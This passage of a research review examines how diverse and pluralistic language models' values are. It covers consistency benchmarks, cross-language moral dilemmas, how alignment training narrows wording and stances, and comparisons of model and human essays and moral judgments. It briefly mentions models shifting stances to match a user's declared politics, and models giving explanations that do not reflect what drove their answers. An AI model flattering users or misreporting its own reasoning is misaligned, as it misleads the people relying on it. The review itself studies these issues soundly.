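Removing refusals hardly changes these scores, although Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused at least one prompt in almost half of the pairs and was just as consistent in the rest. Other noncommittal answers may affect the scores. In 15% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to both prompts that it lacked information, and the benchmark also treats matching neutral answers as consistent.

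A low score is harder to interpret because the prompts tell the model to explain why it believes something, so a model that argues both sides may just be following instructions. GPT-4o scored only 24.6, yet it never changed its majority stance when Alali and colleagues reversed their questions. It appears to have stable default stances on many issues and still argue the other side on request. Steerable pluralism depends on that flexibility, so a high VAL-Bench score doesn't necessarily mean a model is more pluralistic.

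### The same dilemmas in different languages

When a model's stance changes with the language of the prompt, the cause is unclear. A question in Turkish may lead the model to draw on Turkish texts and the values in them, or it may be a cue to what the user wants to hear. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues found that stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to islands in the Aegean when asked in Greek, and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

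To find out whether such differences represent the speakers of each language, researchers need to know what those speakers think. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages. Native speakers of each language had judged one set of these dilemmas. The table shows how well the models matched the majority judgment in each language, measured by weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match.

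| Language | Match with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The match was much worse in Arabic and Hindi. It should be similarly good in every language if switching languages gave a model access to the speakers' values. The researchers also checked whether the moral values people reported in a questionnaire predicted the models' choices. None did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and concern for others' welfare was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages.

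The models' reasoning differed less than their judgments. One model, Qwen-3.5-27B, most often explained its judgments in five of the six languages using utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences. Duty-based reasoning dominated only in Hindi.

These differences are too systematic to be pure chance, but they do not closely match the values of the language communities. Models' weaker skills in some languages may be part of the reason. A model that misunderstands a dilemma in Hindi could give a different answer without applying different values. Majority judgments also hide disagreement among speakers of the same language.

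The poor match in some languages makes it less likely that the varied answers in Xu and Zhang's multilingual experiment reflected real differences in values. But Farid and colleagues changed the language of the whole prompt and used different questions, so their study does not settle why the answers in Xu and Zhang's experiment varied.

### People change their answers too

One might reply that we demand more of models than of people when we use these tests. Survey researchers know that people's answers shift with the wording of a question, but we don't usually conclude that people therefore have no values. Someone who cares deeply about both relieving suffering and protecting life may waver over euthanasia because those values conflict.

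Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, provide the best support for this reply. They gave models and 165 people paraphrases of the same questions, or related questions on the same topic. Large models were at least as consistent as the people. Like people, models with alignment training were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights. We would not expect this pattern from random instability alone.

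However, the comparison may favour the models, because the researchers measured changes in each model's probabilities but had only single answers from people. A model that moved from 60–40 in favour to 60–40 against would receive a small inconsistency score even though its most likely answer had reversed, while a person who switched sides would receive the maximum.

Other evidence on whether models' answers vary more than people's is mixed. Röttger and colleagues describe the instability in their political compass experiments as "much more extreme" than in people, but they did not test people. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Cheung and others that found models far more sensitive than people to the framing of moral dilemmas. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models' answers varied less over 200 samples than human answers did. But the human variation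 includes disagreement between people, so this does not show that a model is steadier than any one person.

The reply is strongest when the considerations on each side are closely balanced, or when a new argument gives someone a reason to reconsider. It is much weaker when a stance changes with the order of the options or the user's declared politics. People also sometimes agree out of politeness, but such agreement is poor evidence of what they value. If a resident praises the car ban to a cyclist and condemns it to a taxi driver, neither stance is a reliable guide to the resident's priorities.

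## Models before and after alignment training

Developers usually train a language model in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In the second, called alignment training or post-training, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

The strongest argument for treating varied text as a sign of pluralism comes from comparing models before and after alignment training. This training often makes both a model's wording and its stances more uniform. If variety in wording and variety in stance reliably fell together, a quick count of shared words could replace the slow work of sorting answers by stance.

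### How one kind of training can narrow both

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They analyse a common method in which raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. A penalty, weighted by *β*, discourages large departures from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative that skips the second model, has the same ideal result.

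Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers one answer to another. If training works perfectly, the model's odds of giving the first answer become

new odds = starting odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the effect when *β* is 0.1 and the model starts with even odds.

| Raters' preferences | Probability of the majority's answer after training |
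|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% |
| 55–45 | 88% |
| 60–40 | 98.3% |
| 80–20 | 99.9999% |

The same formula applies whether the two answers differ in stance or wording. A mild preference for one synonym could therefore nearly eliminate the other, just as a majority for the car ban could nearly eliminate opposition to it. Slocum and colleagues argue that this mechanism reduces both the variety of a model's language and the range of social views it expresses.

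Under the formula, variation in wording and variation in stance can shrink by different amounts, depending on how lopsided the raters' preferences are on each. If raters have no preference between "car" and "vehicle" but split 80–20 on the ban, the trained model will keep using both words but almost always take the majority's stance. If raters are evenly divided on the ban but 80% of them prefer a formal tone, the model's tone will become uniform while its stances stay split.

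### Llama 2 before and after

Lake and colleagues measured wording and stance on the same questions. They compared three versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023: the base model, the alignment-trained chat version, and the base model with a prompt containing three example questions and human-written answers. All three had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That is small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

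Each version answered each of 434 short questions on controversial topics five times. The researchers reduced words to their stems, then measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of distinct stems found in both by the number found in either. They thought this overlap might reflect distributional pluralism, in which repeated answers match the spread of views in a population. They also had GPT-4 label the stance of every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

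| Version | Word overlap | Stances |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | Mostly "yes" or "no", with few "both" |
| Base model with examples | 0.23 | More consistent than the base model |
| Chat version | 0.36 | Mostly "both", and much more consistent than the base model |

Word overlap and consistency rose together, whether through training or a few examples in the prompt. This is the most direct evidence that word overlap can track stance entropy.

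Suppose the base model answers the car-ban question "yes" three times and "no" twice, while the chat version presents both sides all five times. The stance entropy falls from 0.97 bits to zero. If the city's residents are split 60–40, the base model matches them exactly. The chat version doesn't match them at all, since no resident's answer is "both", so it has lost distributional pluralism. But someone who reads only one answer gets one side from the base model and both sides from the chat version, which is a gain in Overton pluralism.

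Lake and colleagues interpret their results this way. So even if word overlap measured stance entropy perfectly, it would be a misleading measure of Overton pluralism, which rose in their experiment as the text became less varied.

Both conclusions need some qualification. The researchers inferred the loss of distributional pluralism from more uniform answers. They did not compare the answers with a survey, so they did not measure whether the match with any population got worse. An answer labeled "both" presents two perspectives, but it may present one of them poorly. Some of the questions are also at least partly factual, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides of that question is not clearly an improvement.

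Length may account for part of the increase in overlap. The chat version's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and longer answers on the same topic are more likely to share common words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's answers had an even higher overlap, 0.45, and were only about a quarter as long as the chat version's.

### Which views disappear

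More uniform answers would matter less if training removed only bad ones. Lake and colleagues tested this on 50 other open-ended questions, most of which asked for information or advice. GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how fully the chat version's answer covered it. The base model's answers that contained something the chat version left out were usually unhelpful. The researchers concluded that alignment training mostly filters out poor material and combines the useful parts into one longer answer.

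A minority view could still get a low rating for helpfulness because it is unusual. Peter and colleagues instead counted particular ideas. They asked base and aligned models from eight families for solutions to climate change. Alignment training made renewable energy far more prominent, and the odds that a large aligned model mentioned it were about 45 times those of a smaller base model. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became less prominent. In answers about poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning reforms affecting landlords fell about 22-fold.

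Answer length may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Peter and colleagues' prompts included requests for a one-sentence answer, which leaves little room for several ideas. A model that covers many views in a long essay may always give the same one in a short answer. A solution is also a topic rather than a stance or a value, so this experiment shows which options models stop mentioning, but not whether their answers would favor or oppose those options.

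### Which stage of training narrows what

Alignment training has several stages, and comparing only the first and last versions of a model cannot separate the effects of each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested topics. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt.

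The versions follow three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. They first learn to imitate examples from two other models, then go through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but with examples from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models skip the first two stages and go straight to reinforcement learning.

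The table shows how much each stage changed the mean cosine distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over all tasks.

| Route | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing in the Think models happened before any training on preferences, so Slocum and colleagues' formula cannot explain it. The training examples seem to matter a great deal. The first Instruct model started as a copy of the Think model after its training on examples, and further training on more varied sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, but its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was only 50–61%, compared with 93% for Think.

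Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the narrowing remained among correct answers alone, using six tasks with checkable answers. The share remaining was 57–64% in mathematics, 83% on a test of following instructions and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the lost variety on those programming problems but little of it on the instruction test. Questions about values have no answer key, so this method cannot separate lost errors from lost opinions.

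None of the four scores in the study measures stance. The results for PRISM, a set of prompts on contested topics, show how much the choice of score matters.

| Score on PRISM | Base | Final Think | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, adjusted for length | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Effective number of distinct answers, from embeddings | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
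| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The word-based score roughly tripled while mean cosine distance fell by 78%. Someone who measured only n-grams would conclude that alignment training made the answers much more varied. Lake and colleagues found less variety after alignment, but their measure compares words between answers, while distinct n-grams also depend on repetition within each answer. A base model that repeats its own phrases gets a low n-gram score even if no two of its answers are alike. "Varied wording" can therefore rise or fall with alignment training, depending on how it is defined.

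The contradiction score comes closest to measuring stance. A small model matches the sentences of two answers by position and estimates whether each pair agrees or conflicts. Scores above 1 mean that conflicts outweigh agreement. Think and Instruct had almost the same cosine distance on PRISM, but Think's contradiction score was above 1 and Instruct's was below it. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that Instruct's stances became more uniform, but say they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several stances or incoherence.

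Sentences can contradict each other without expressing different opinions. Think's highest contradiction score, 1.12, was for short stories, where the hero may live in one story and die in another without any disagreement about values. The researchers acknowledge that a model's text could vary widely even after the model has lost whole viewpoints, or look uniform even though the model has kept the stances that matter most.

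### Training models to keep more variety

If training narrows a model's answers, changing the training might prevent it. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the usual penalty into two parts. One part rewards entropy, with a weight of *α*, and the other keeps the model close to its starting point, with a weight of *β*. The new odds are then

new odds = (starting odds)^(*β*/*α*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*α*)

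In standard training, *α* equals *β*. When *α* is 1 and the starting odds are even, an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the model's answers. The ratio *α*/*β* acts like a temperature for whole responses instead of single tokens, so raising it never makes a less likely response become more likely than another that was ahead of it.

The researchers got the best results from settings between standard training and a proportional match. In one of their main examples, with a ratio of 2 and a *β* of 0.1, the formula still turns an 80–20 split into about 99.9–0.1. Moving closer to a proportional match preserves more minority preferences but lowers quality. It may also preserve noise, since raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one training dataset, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error.

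To measure the effects, Slocum and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 chat prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of surface form and of perspectives using separate instructions. This is better than a single diversity rating because the two scores can differ. But the instruction for perspectives covers "viewpoints or approaches", so two ways of organising a holiday could count as different perspectives. The same model gave both ratings, so an impression of varied wording could have influenced its rating of perspectives.

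In a more direct test of stance, each model wrote 32 free-form responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o-mini rated every response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 produced a wider spread of stances than standard DPO. In this experiment, a change in training increased both the variety of text and the spread of stances, which supports the case for a link between them.

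Sampling from the standard DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 widened the range of stances by a similar amount, but much of the text became garbled. One response to a statement about class and nationality broke down into fragments of code, run-together words and several languages, yet GPT-4o-mini scored it as strong agreement. The scale had no option for text without a clear stance, so garbled text could be counted as political diversity. A measure of stance that assigns a position to every response can therefore fail in the same way as a count of distinct words.

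*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) evaluates how well a model's answers match a target distribution, which is a closer measure of distributional pluralism than variety alone. It finds that current alignment training can worsen this match, reduce the range of valid answers a model covers, and make the model worse at adapting to new information in its prompt. The paper also introduces a collection of data for training models to produce whole distributions of answers. Models trained on it matched target distributions better than even base models did, which the paper describes as a first. Alignment training can therefore improve how well a model represents a distribution when developers train for that goal.

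### Too much variety, and the right amount of the wrong kind

Models can also be more varied than the people they are meant to represent. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. The ratio is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied.

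On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar programs were instead of counting exact matches. Two models were too varied and two were too uniform, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Some small models trained on an artificial language were also too varied. For opinion surveys, the researchers described a demographic group to each model, asked it to choose an answer, and compared its probabilities with the group's real answers. The typical result was too little variety or about the right amount. The table shows the median ratios before any further training.

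| Model | General Social Survey (US) | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Qwen3.5-2B's answers were almost exactly as varied as people's, but they were distributed differently across the options. The median total variation distance was at least 0.318 for every model on every survey, so in a typical case at least 31.8% of this model's answers would have to change to match people's.

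A model that swapped a city's most and least popular views, as in the earlier example of car-free streets, would likewise have a ratio of exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model whose distribution is close enough to the target must also have about the right variety, but a model with the right variety can still have a distribution far from the target.

Further training on real survey answers improved both measures. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1, and with all the data the median distance fell to between 0.057 and 0.109. Small amounts of data could make results worse, as with Qwen3.5-2B, whose ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to about 1.

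### When temperature, prompts or rewards change

Alignment training can reduce both varied wording and varied stances, even if neither controls the other. Text variety may therefore track stance variety across versions of a model, but stop doing so once someone changes the text by other means. Similarly, cold weather reduces both cycling and outdoor dining. If cafés installed patio heaters, the diners would return but the cyclists would not, so full tables would no longer indicate busy cycle lanes.

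Temperature is the easiest setting to change, and Xu and Zhang found that raising it can vary open-ended answers with little effect on survey answers. Slocum and colleagues found that embedding distance kept rising with temperature, while their judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse in both form and perspective.

Prompts have mixed effects. Lake and colleagues gave the base model example answers, which made both its wording and its stances more uniform. Peter and colleagues told several commercial models to brainstorm solutions that were as different as possible before answering. The ideas in the final answers became more varied according to an embedding score, but most answers still left out alternative economic systems.

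Rewards can move variety in wording and variety in values in opposite directions, as happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded accuracy on subjective questions. In the Think models, the reinforcement learning stage made embeddings more varied on most tasks but wording more uniform on nearly all of them. Soft Preference Learning, by contrast, increased both text variety and the spread of stances.

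Text variety is still useful for comparing successive versions of a model if the developer trains them in the same way and samples them with the same prompts and temperature. A sudden fall in text variety is then a good reason to check whether stances have narrowed too. If any of these conditions change, the developer would have to classify the stances in answers to a sample of contested questions and show that text variety still predicts how varied those stances are before relying on it again.

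## Essays and moral judgments by models and by people

Comparing versions of a model shows how training changed its answers, but not whether those answers are narrow by human standards. People also repeat one another, so judging narrowness requires a human baseline as well as a diversity score. To provide that baseline, several research teams have collected answers to the same questions from people and models, then coded the arguments or values in them.

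### Main arguments in newspaper debates

For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) used essays from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which invited writers answered a shared question. They selected 195 debates with 1,039 human essays, typically about 350 words long. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote essays on the same questions. In the basic condition, each model received only the question and wrote as many separate essays as there were human writers.

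A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, coded the essays in two steps:

1. It extracted each essay's main argument, which is the overall claim the essay defends, and its sub-arguments, which are the points that support or qualify that claim.
2. It compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different.

The researchers counted the first two labels as a match. Two of them labelled 100 pairs by hand. Their labels agreed 90% of the time on whether a pair matched, and the model's labels agreed with each researcher's 93% of the time. Agreement on the exact label was only 63% to 72%, so the broader division into matches and non-matches is safer to use.

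The unique rate is the share of arguments that have no match among the other arguments in a sample from the same group and debate. The samples for people and models must be the same size, because a larger sample offers more chances of a match. Kim and colleagues used samples of five arguments, or fewer if a debate had fewer human writers.

Suppose nine residents write essays about the car ban. Two make the same argument, and the other seven each make a different one. In a random sample of five essays, an essay by one of the seven is always unique. An essay by one of the two is unique only if the sample leaves out the other, which happens half the time. The unique rate is therefore (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89%. Five models that all make the same argument have a unique rate of zero.

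On average, 65.3% of the human main arguments in a debate were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. But the researchers used only one representative argument from each model's essays, which could hide variation among the rest. The 3.4% is strong evidence that different models converge, but it doesn't measure how much one model's essays vary. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between randomly chosen human and model essays.

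The pattern also appeared in longer essays from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a political and literary magazine. In these essays, 78.6% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. In the six most recent forums, the figures were 84.0% and 35.6%. Some of those forums took place after some models' training data ended, so memorization of the original discussions is unlikely to explain all of the convergence.

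Models also gave similar reasons for the same conclusion. In 16 newspaper debates, at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. In those essays, 41.0% of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case or a specific remedy, such as bicycle lanes with a physical barrier, while models more often appealed to general principles or unnamed research.

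### Nine writers on cleanliness

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows some of the main arguments and who made them. The last column covers a second condition, in which each model had to write a set of essays in one response and make them as different as possible.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models given only the question (of 5) | Models asked for diverse essays (of 5) |
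|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene, but stop pursuing total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve hand washing to prevent illness | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Advertisers keep the obsession alive by exploiting social anxieties | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obsession with sterility isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |

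When models received only the question, every model's representative argument was a call for moderation. When asked for diversity, most models made the arguments about hand washing and advertising, but the arguments about culture and religion each came from only one model. Models asked for diversity also made arguments that none of the nine people had made.

A count of stances would miss much of this. The writer who blames advertisers and the writers who recommend moderation could all answer "yes" to the question. The writer on religious purification doesn't clearly answer "yes" or "no".

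### Balanced sides, missing reasons

Of the 195 debates, 97 had two clear sides. For these, Kim and colleagues also had a model label each essay's stance and how strong that stance was.

| Share of essays | People | Models given only the question | Models asked for diverse essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Take a strong stance on either side | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

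Asking for diversity brought the share of supporting essays to within 0.1 percentage points of the human share. But across all 195 debates, a typical model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people made.

Even without the diversity prompt, the split between stances was a poor guide to how varied the arguments were. People's essays were 49.7% for, 43.1% against and 7.2% neutral, an effective number of 2.46 stances. The models' essays were 56.1% for, 34.5% against and 9.4% neutral, an effective number of 2.49. By that measure the models were as varied as the people, but their main arguments were far less varied. Similarly, a council could hear equal numbers of speakers for and against a car ban but learn nothing about access for disabled residents, because every supporter talks about clean air and every opponent about trade.

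The stance shares also pool 97 debates, so the 49.6% figure can't show that stances were balanced within any one debate. The finding of a gap in strong stances is tentative because the labelling model matched a researcher's stance labels on only 14 of 20 essays.

A model can produce many unique arguments and still miss many of the ones people make. With the diversity prompt, Gemini's unique rate rose to 82%, above the human rate, but it still covered only 55% of the human arguments, which in Wu and Bodhwani's terms is plenty of variety but limited coverage. GPT's unique rate was 45%, and the other three models were in between.

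Combining the diverse essays from all five models raised coverage to 73.9%. The combined essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. Using several models therefore helps, but mostly with the more common views.

Between 48% and 60% of each model's diverse main arguments matched something a human writer had said. This match rate is only a rough guide to validity, the share of presented views that people support, because the average debate had about five human writers, who could easily leave out a widely held view.

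### Extracting opinions before measuring their spread

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had a model extract the opinions from each response before measuring how much those opinions varied, to keep background and polite hedging out of the score. The test covered seven models and 100 questions that people had asked chatbots.

The extracting model, DeepSeek V3.2, kept statements that someone could agree or disagree with, such as value judgments and claims about what should be done. It left out neutral facts, practical instructions, descriptions of an assigned persona and empty hedges such as "It's complex". In a manual check of 398 extracted statements, 98.2% were accurate. Yao then converted the statements to embeddings and calculated the average distance between them, so greetings and formatting no longer affected the score.

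Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and telling the model to "consider diverse perspectives" each had almost no effect on the spread of opinions. Giving the model a different occupation in each call, such as elementary school teacher, increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods. With a long persona, the model produced fewer opinions than with no persona, 204 per question instead of 338, but they fell into 13% to 61% more categories when Yao compared equal numbers of opinions.

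Asking for diversity had a much larger effect in Kim and colleagues' study, probably because their models wrote all the essays in one response, so each new essay could be based on the earlier ones and argue something different. Yao's models generated each answer in a separate call, without access to the others. Jang and colleagues found a similar difference between listing answers and sampling them one at a time.

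Extraction removes only some of the surface variation. DeepSeek had instructions to keep the original wording where possible, so two phrasings of one opinion still had different embeddings. Embeddings can also place opposing statements close together. The instructions did not limit extraction to opinions the response endorsed, so a response that reports both sides of a dispute could yield two opposed opinions. That is useful for studying Overton pluralism, but misleading if a researcher treats the opinions as the model's own. Yao notes that the method measures which views appear, not whether they appear as often as in a real population.

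Masking is another way to remove irrelevant variation. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared models' feedback on student essays with 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. They replaced quotations from the students with placeholders, because comments on different essays will quote different words. Before masking, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than the teachers' comments, measured with embeddings. After masking, they were 48% to 59% more similar, so some of the models' apparent variety had come from the students' words.

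Tan and colleagues also coded each comment by the kind of work it called for from the student. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as correcting spelling, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Prompts and training meant to increase diversity mostly changed surface features of the models' comments and did not broaden the kinds of work they called for.

### Values in everyday moral judgments

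A study of values needs to group the reasons people give in arguments by the consideration behind them. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this with posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each with a verdict and an explanation.

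The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to retell each post without the forum's usual phrasing, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This made the tested models less likely to recall the original replies or to side with the person telling the story.

Ten models judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the forum's share. The GPT models differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points on average. A mixed panel of models did slightly better, with an average gap of 22 points.

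These gaps are large. The researchers divided the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups by how much people agreed, from 50–60% on the majority side to 90–100%. A model that split its verdicts evenly on every dilemma would miss the human split by about 25 points on average, so the GPT models did no better overall than that. The GPT models did well when people agreed, but missed by about 34 points on the most divided dilemmas, where an even split would miss by only about 5.

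To compare values, the researchers used a model to extract 3,783 value expressions from the explanations. They grouped these by embedding, had GPT-4o-mini name and tidy the groups, and asked five people to revise the result. Four arrived at the same 60 values.

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

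The gap between people and models was smaller within a single dilemma. The researchers calculated normalised entropy, which is 0 when every explanation names the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, those averages correspond to about ten equally common values for people and seven for models. People may vary the values they mention between dilemmas more than models do, which would widen the gap when all the dilemmas are pooled.

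Both figures depend on the list of values, which treats care, compassion and nurturing as three values, and welfare and well-being as two. A shorter list might reduce or increase the gap between people and models, depending on which of these terms each group prefers.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts and stated reasons more directly in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Three people and several models judged each of 500 short cases. For some cases, they also chose from a fixed list of moral principles, such as harm, justice and keeping promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

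For everyday cases that someone had judged morally wrong, the researchers compared two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of these three models and 0.35 between a person and a model. The models' explanations were therefore more alike than people's, even though people and models usually reached the same verdict. The human figures come from only five annotators, so they are weak evidence of how widely people in general would differ.

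A short explanation may also leave out points that a model can recognise. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of a checklist, weighted by importance, in their ordinary answers, and 84% to 89% when asked to write checklists of their own.

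The models' checklists also included more points that the philosophers had left out than the other way around. Many of these extra points were about good reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions, rather than additional values. Even so, if a model's explanations use a narrow set of values, that is only weak evidence that it would overlook the others if asked to list them.

### Sampling value profiles

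Russo and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how often people name each of the 60 values when they discuss dilemmas on a given topic.
2. Draw a profile at random from those frequencies, such as three values with different weights.
3. Tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely according to that profile and explain its verdict.
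4. Repeat with new profiles until there are as many model verdicts as human ones.

| Measure | People | Models | Models with sampled profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions from the ten leading values | 35.2% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| Mean normalised entropy of values | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Average gap from the human verdicts | – | 22 points (panel) | 8 points |

On the most divided dilemmas, the gap in verdicts fell from 31 points to 5. An even split would do about as well, so that result alone doesn't show that the judgments were based on values rather than coin tosses. The average across all the dilemmas is better evidence, because an even split would miss by about 25 points and the profiles reduced the gap to 8. The verdicts must therefore have followed how far people leaned towards one side.

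The content of the profiles seems to matter too. Russo and colleagues built other profiles from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad areas such as care, fairness and loyalty. Adding these profiles to the prompt gave no improvement.

The 8-point figure may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best result from five settings, which control how far the profiles for a topic can depart from the overall frequencies. The other four settings gave gaps of 12 to 18 points. The improvement was smaller but still substantial on 300 new dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values. The gap fell from 24 points to 11, and normalised entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.55 for people.

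The researchers also merged several profiles into a single answer, which is closer to Overton pluralism. On a seven-point scale, 100 participants rated how well the answers reflected several reasonable perspectives. The merged answers averaged 4.46, modestly higher than the 4.11 for ordinary answers.

### Whether the named values shaped the verdict

A model may name more values without using more values to reach its verdict. With sampled profiles, some of the increase in named values is almost automatic, because the prompt contains the values and an instruction to base the explanation on them. A model could reach the verdict that a driver was wrong to park on the pavement, then justify that same verdict by safety, respect or community, depending on the profile.

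Russo and colleagues raise this possibility. The changed verdicts are evidence against its strongest version, since a model that only swapped its justifications would have kept the same split. But they show only that the profiles as a whole affected the verdicts, not that every value a model named made a difference, or that each one pushed the verdict in the direction a person with that priority would expect.

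Comparing models' and people's explanations of their moral judgments shows which values they express, but is not enough to show which values they act on. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of models' moral explanations, cites experiments in which models gave fluent reasons that did not correspond to what had driven their answers. People also rationalise, so their explanations have the same weakness.

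A more direct test would change one value at a time. A researcher could predict which verdict a higher weight on honesty favours, then present the same dilemma twice, first with a low weight on honesty and then with a high one. If the verdicts moved in the predicted direction, and moved less when the weight on an irrelevant value changed, honesty probably influenced them. The same change should then affect verdicts on other dilemmas that involve honesty.

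### Whom the human answers represent

Human answers are a better baseline than unrelated text, but neither newspaper contributors nor Reddit users are a representative sample of the public. Editors invited the essayists, and the editor of a debate has good reason to choose people who will say different things. Randomly chosen readers might repeat one another more, which would lower the human unique rate.

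The Reddit forum has its own biases. Its users write in English and are comfortable discussing personal conflicts in public. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites an earlier study of moral judgments on Reddit, which found that men and older people were more likely to receive negative verdicts. A model that matched the forum perfectly might reproduce that tendency.

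The studies also compare models with groups of people, so they can't show that a model is narrower than a single person. A columnist who wrote five essays on cleanliness might make the same argument in all of them.

Models did most of the coding, and in the newspaper study Gemini 3 Flash coded essays by another Gemini model. A researcher checked the arguments it extracted from 30 essays, but people wrote all 30, so the check could not show whether it handled model essays differently. If Gemini 3 Flash tended to reduce hedged essays to the same general claim, its coding would make models look more alike than they are.

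Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. When comparing human essays from the same debate, the evaluators rated common arguments above unique ones in 59% to 75% of debates. Training models on such scores may teach them to avoid unusual arguments. But some arguments may be common because they are stronger, and some unique ones may be irrelevant or mistaken.

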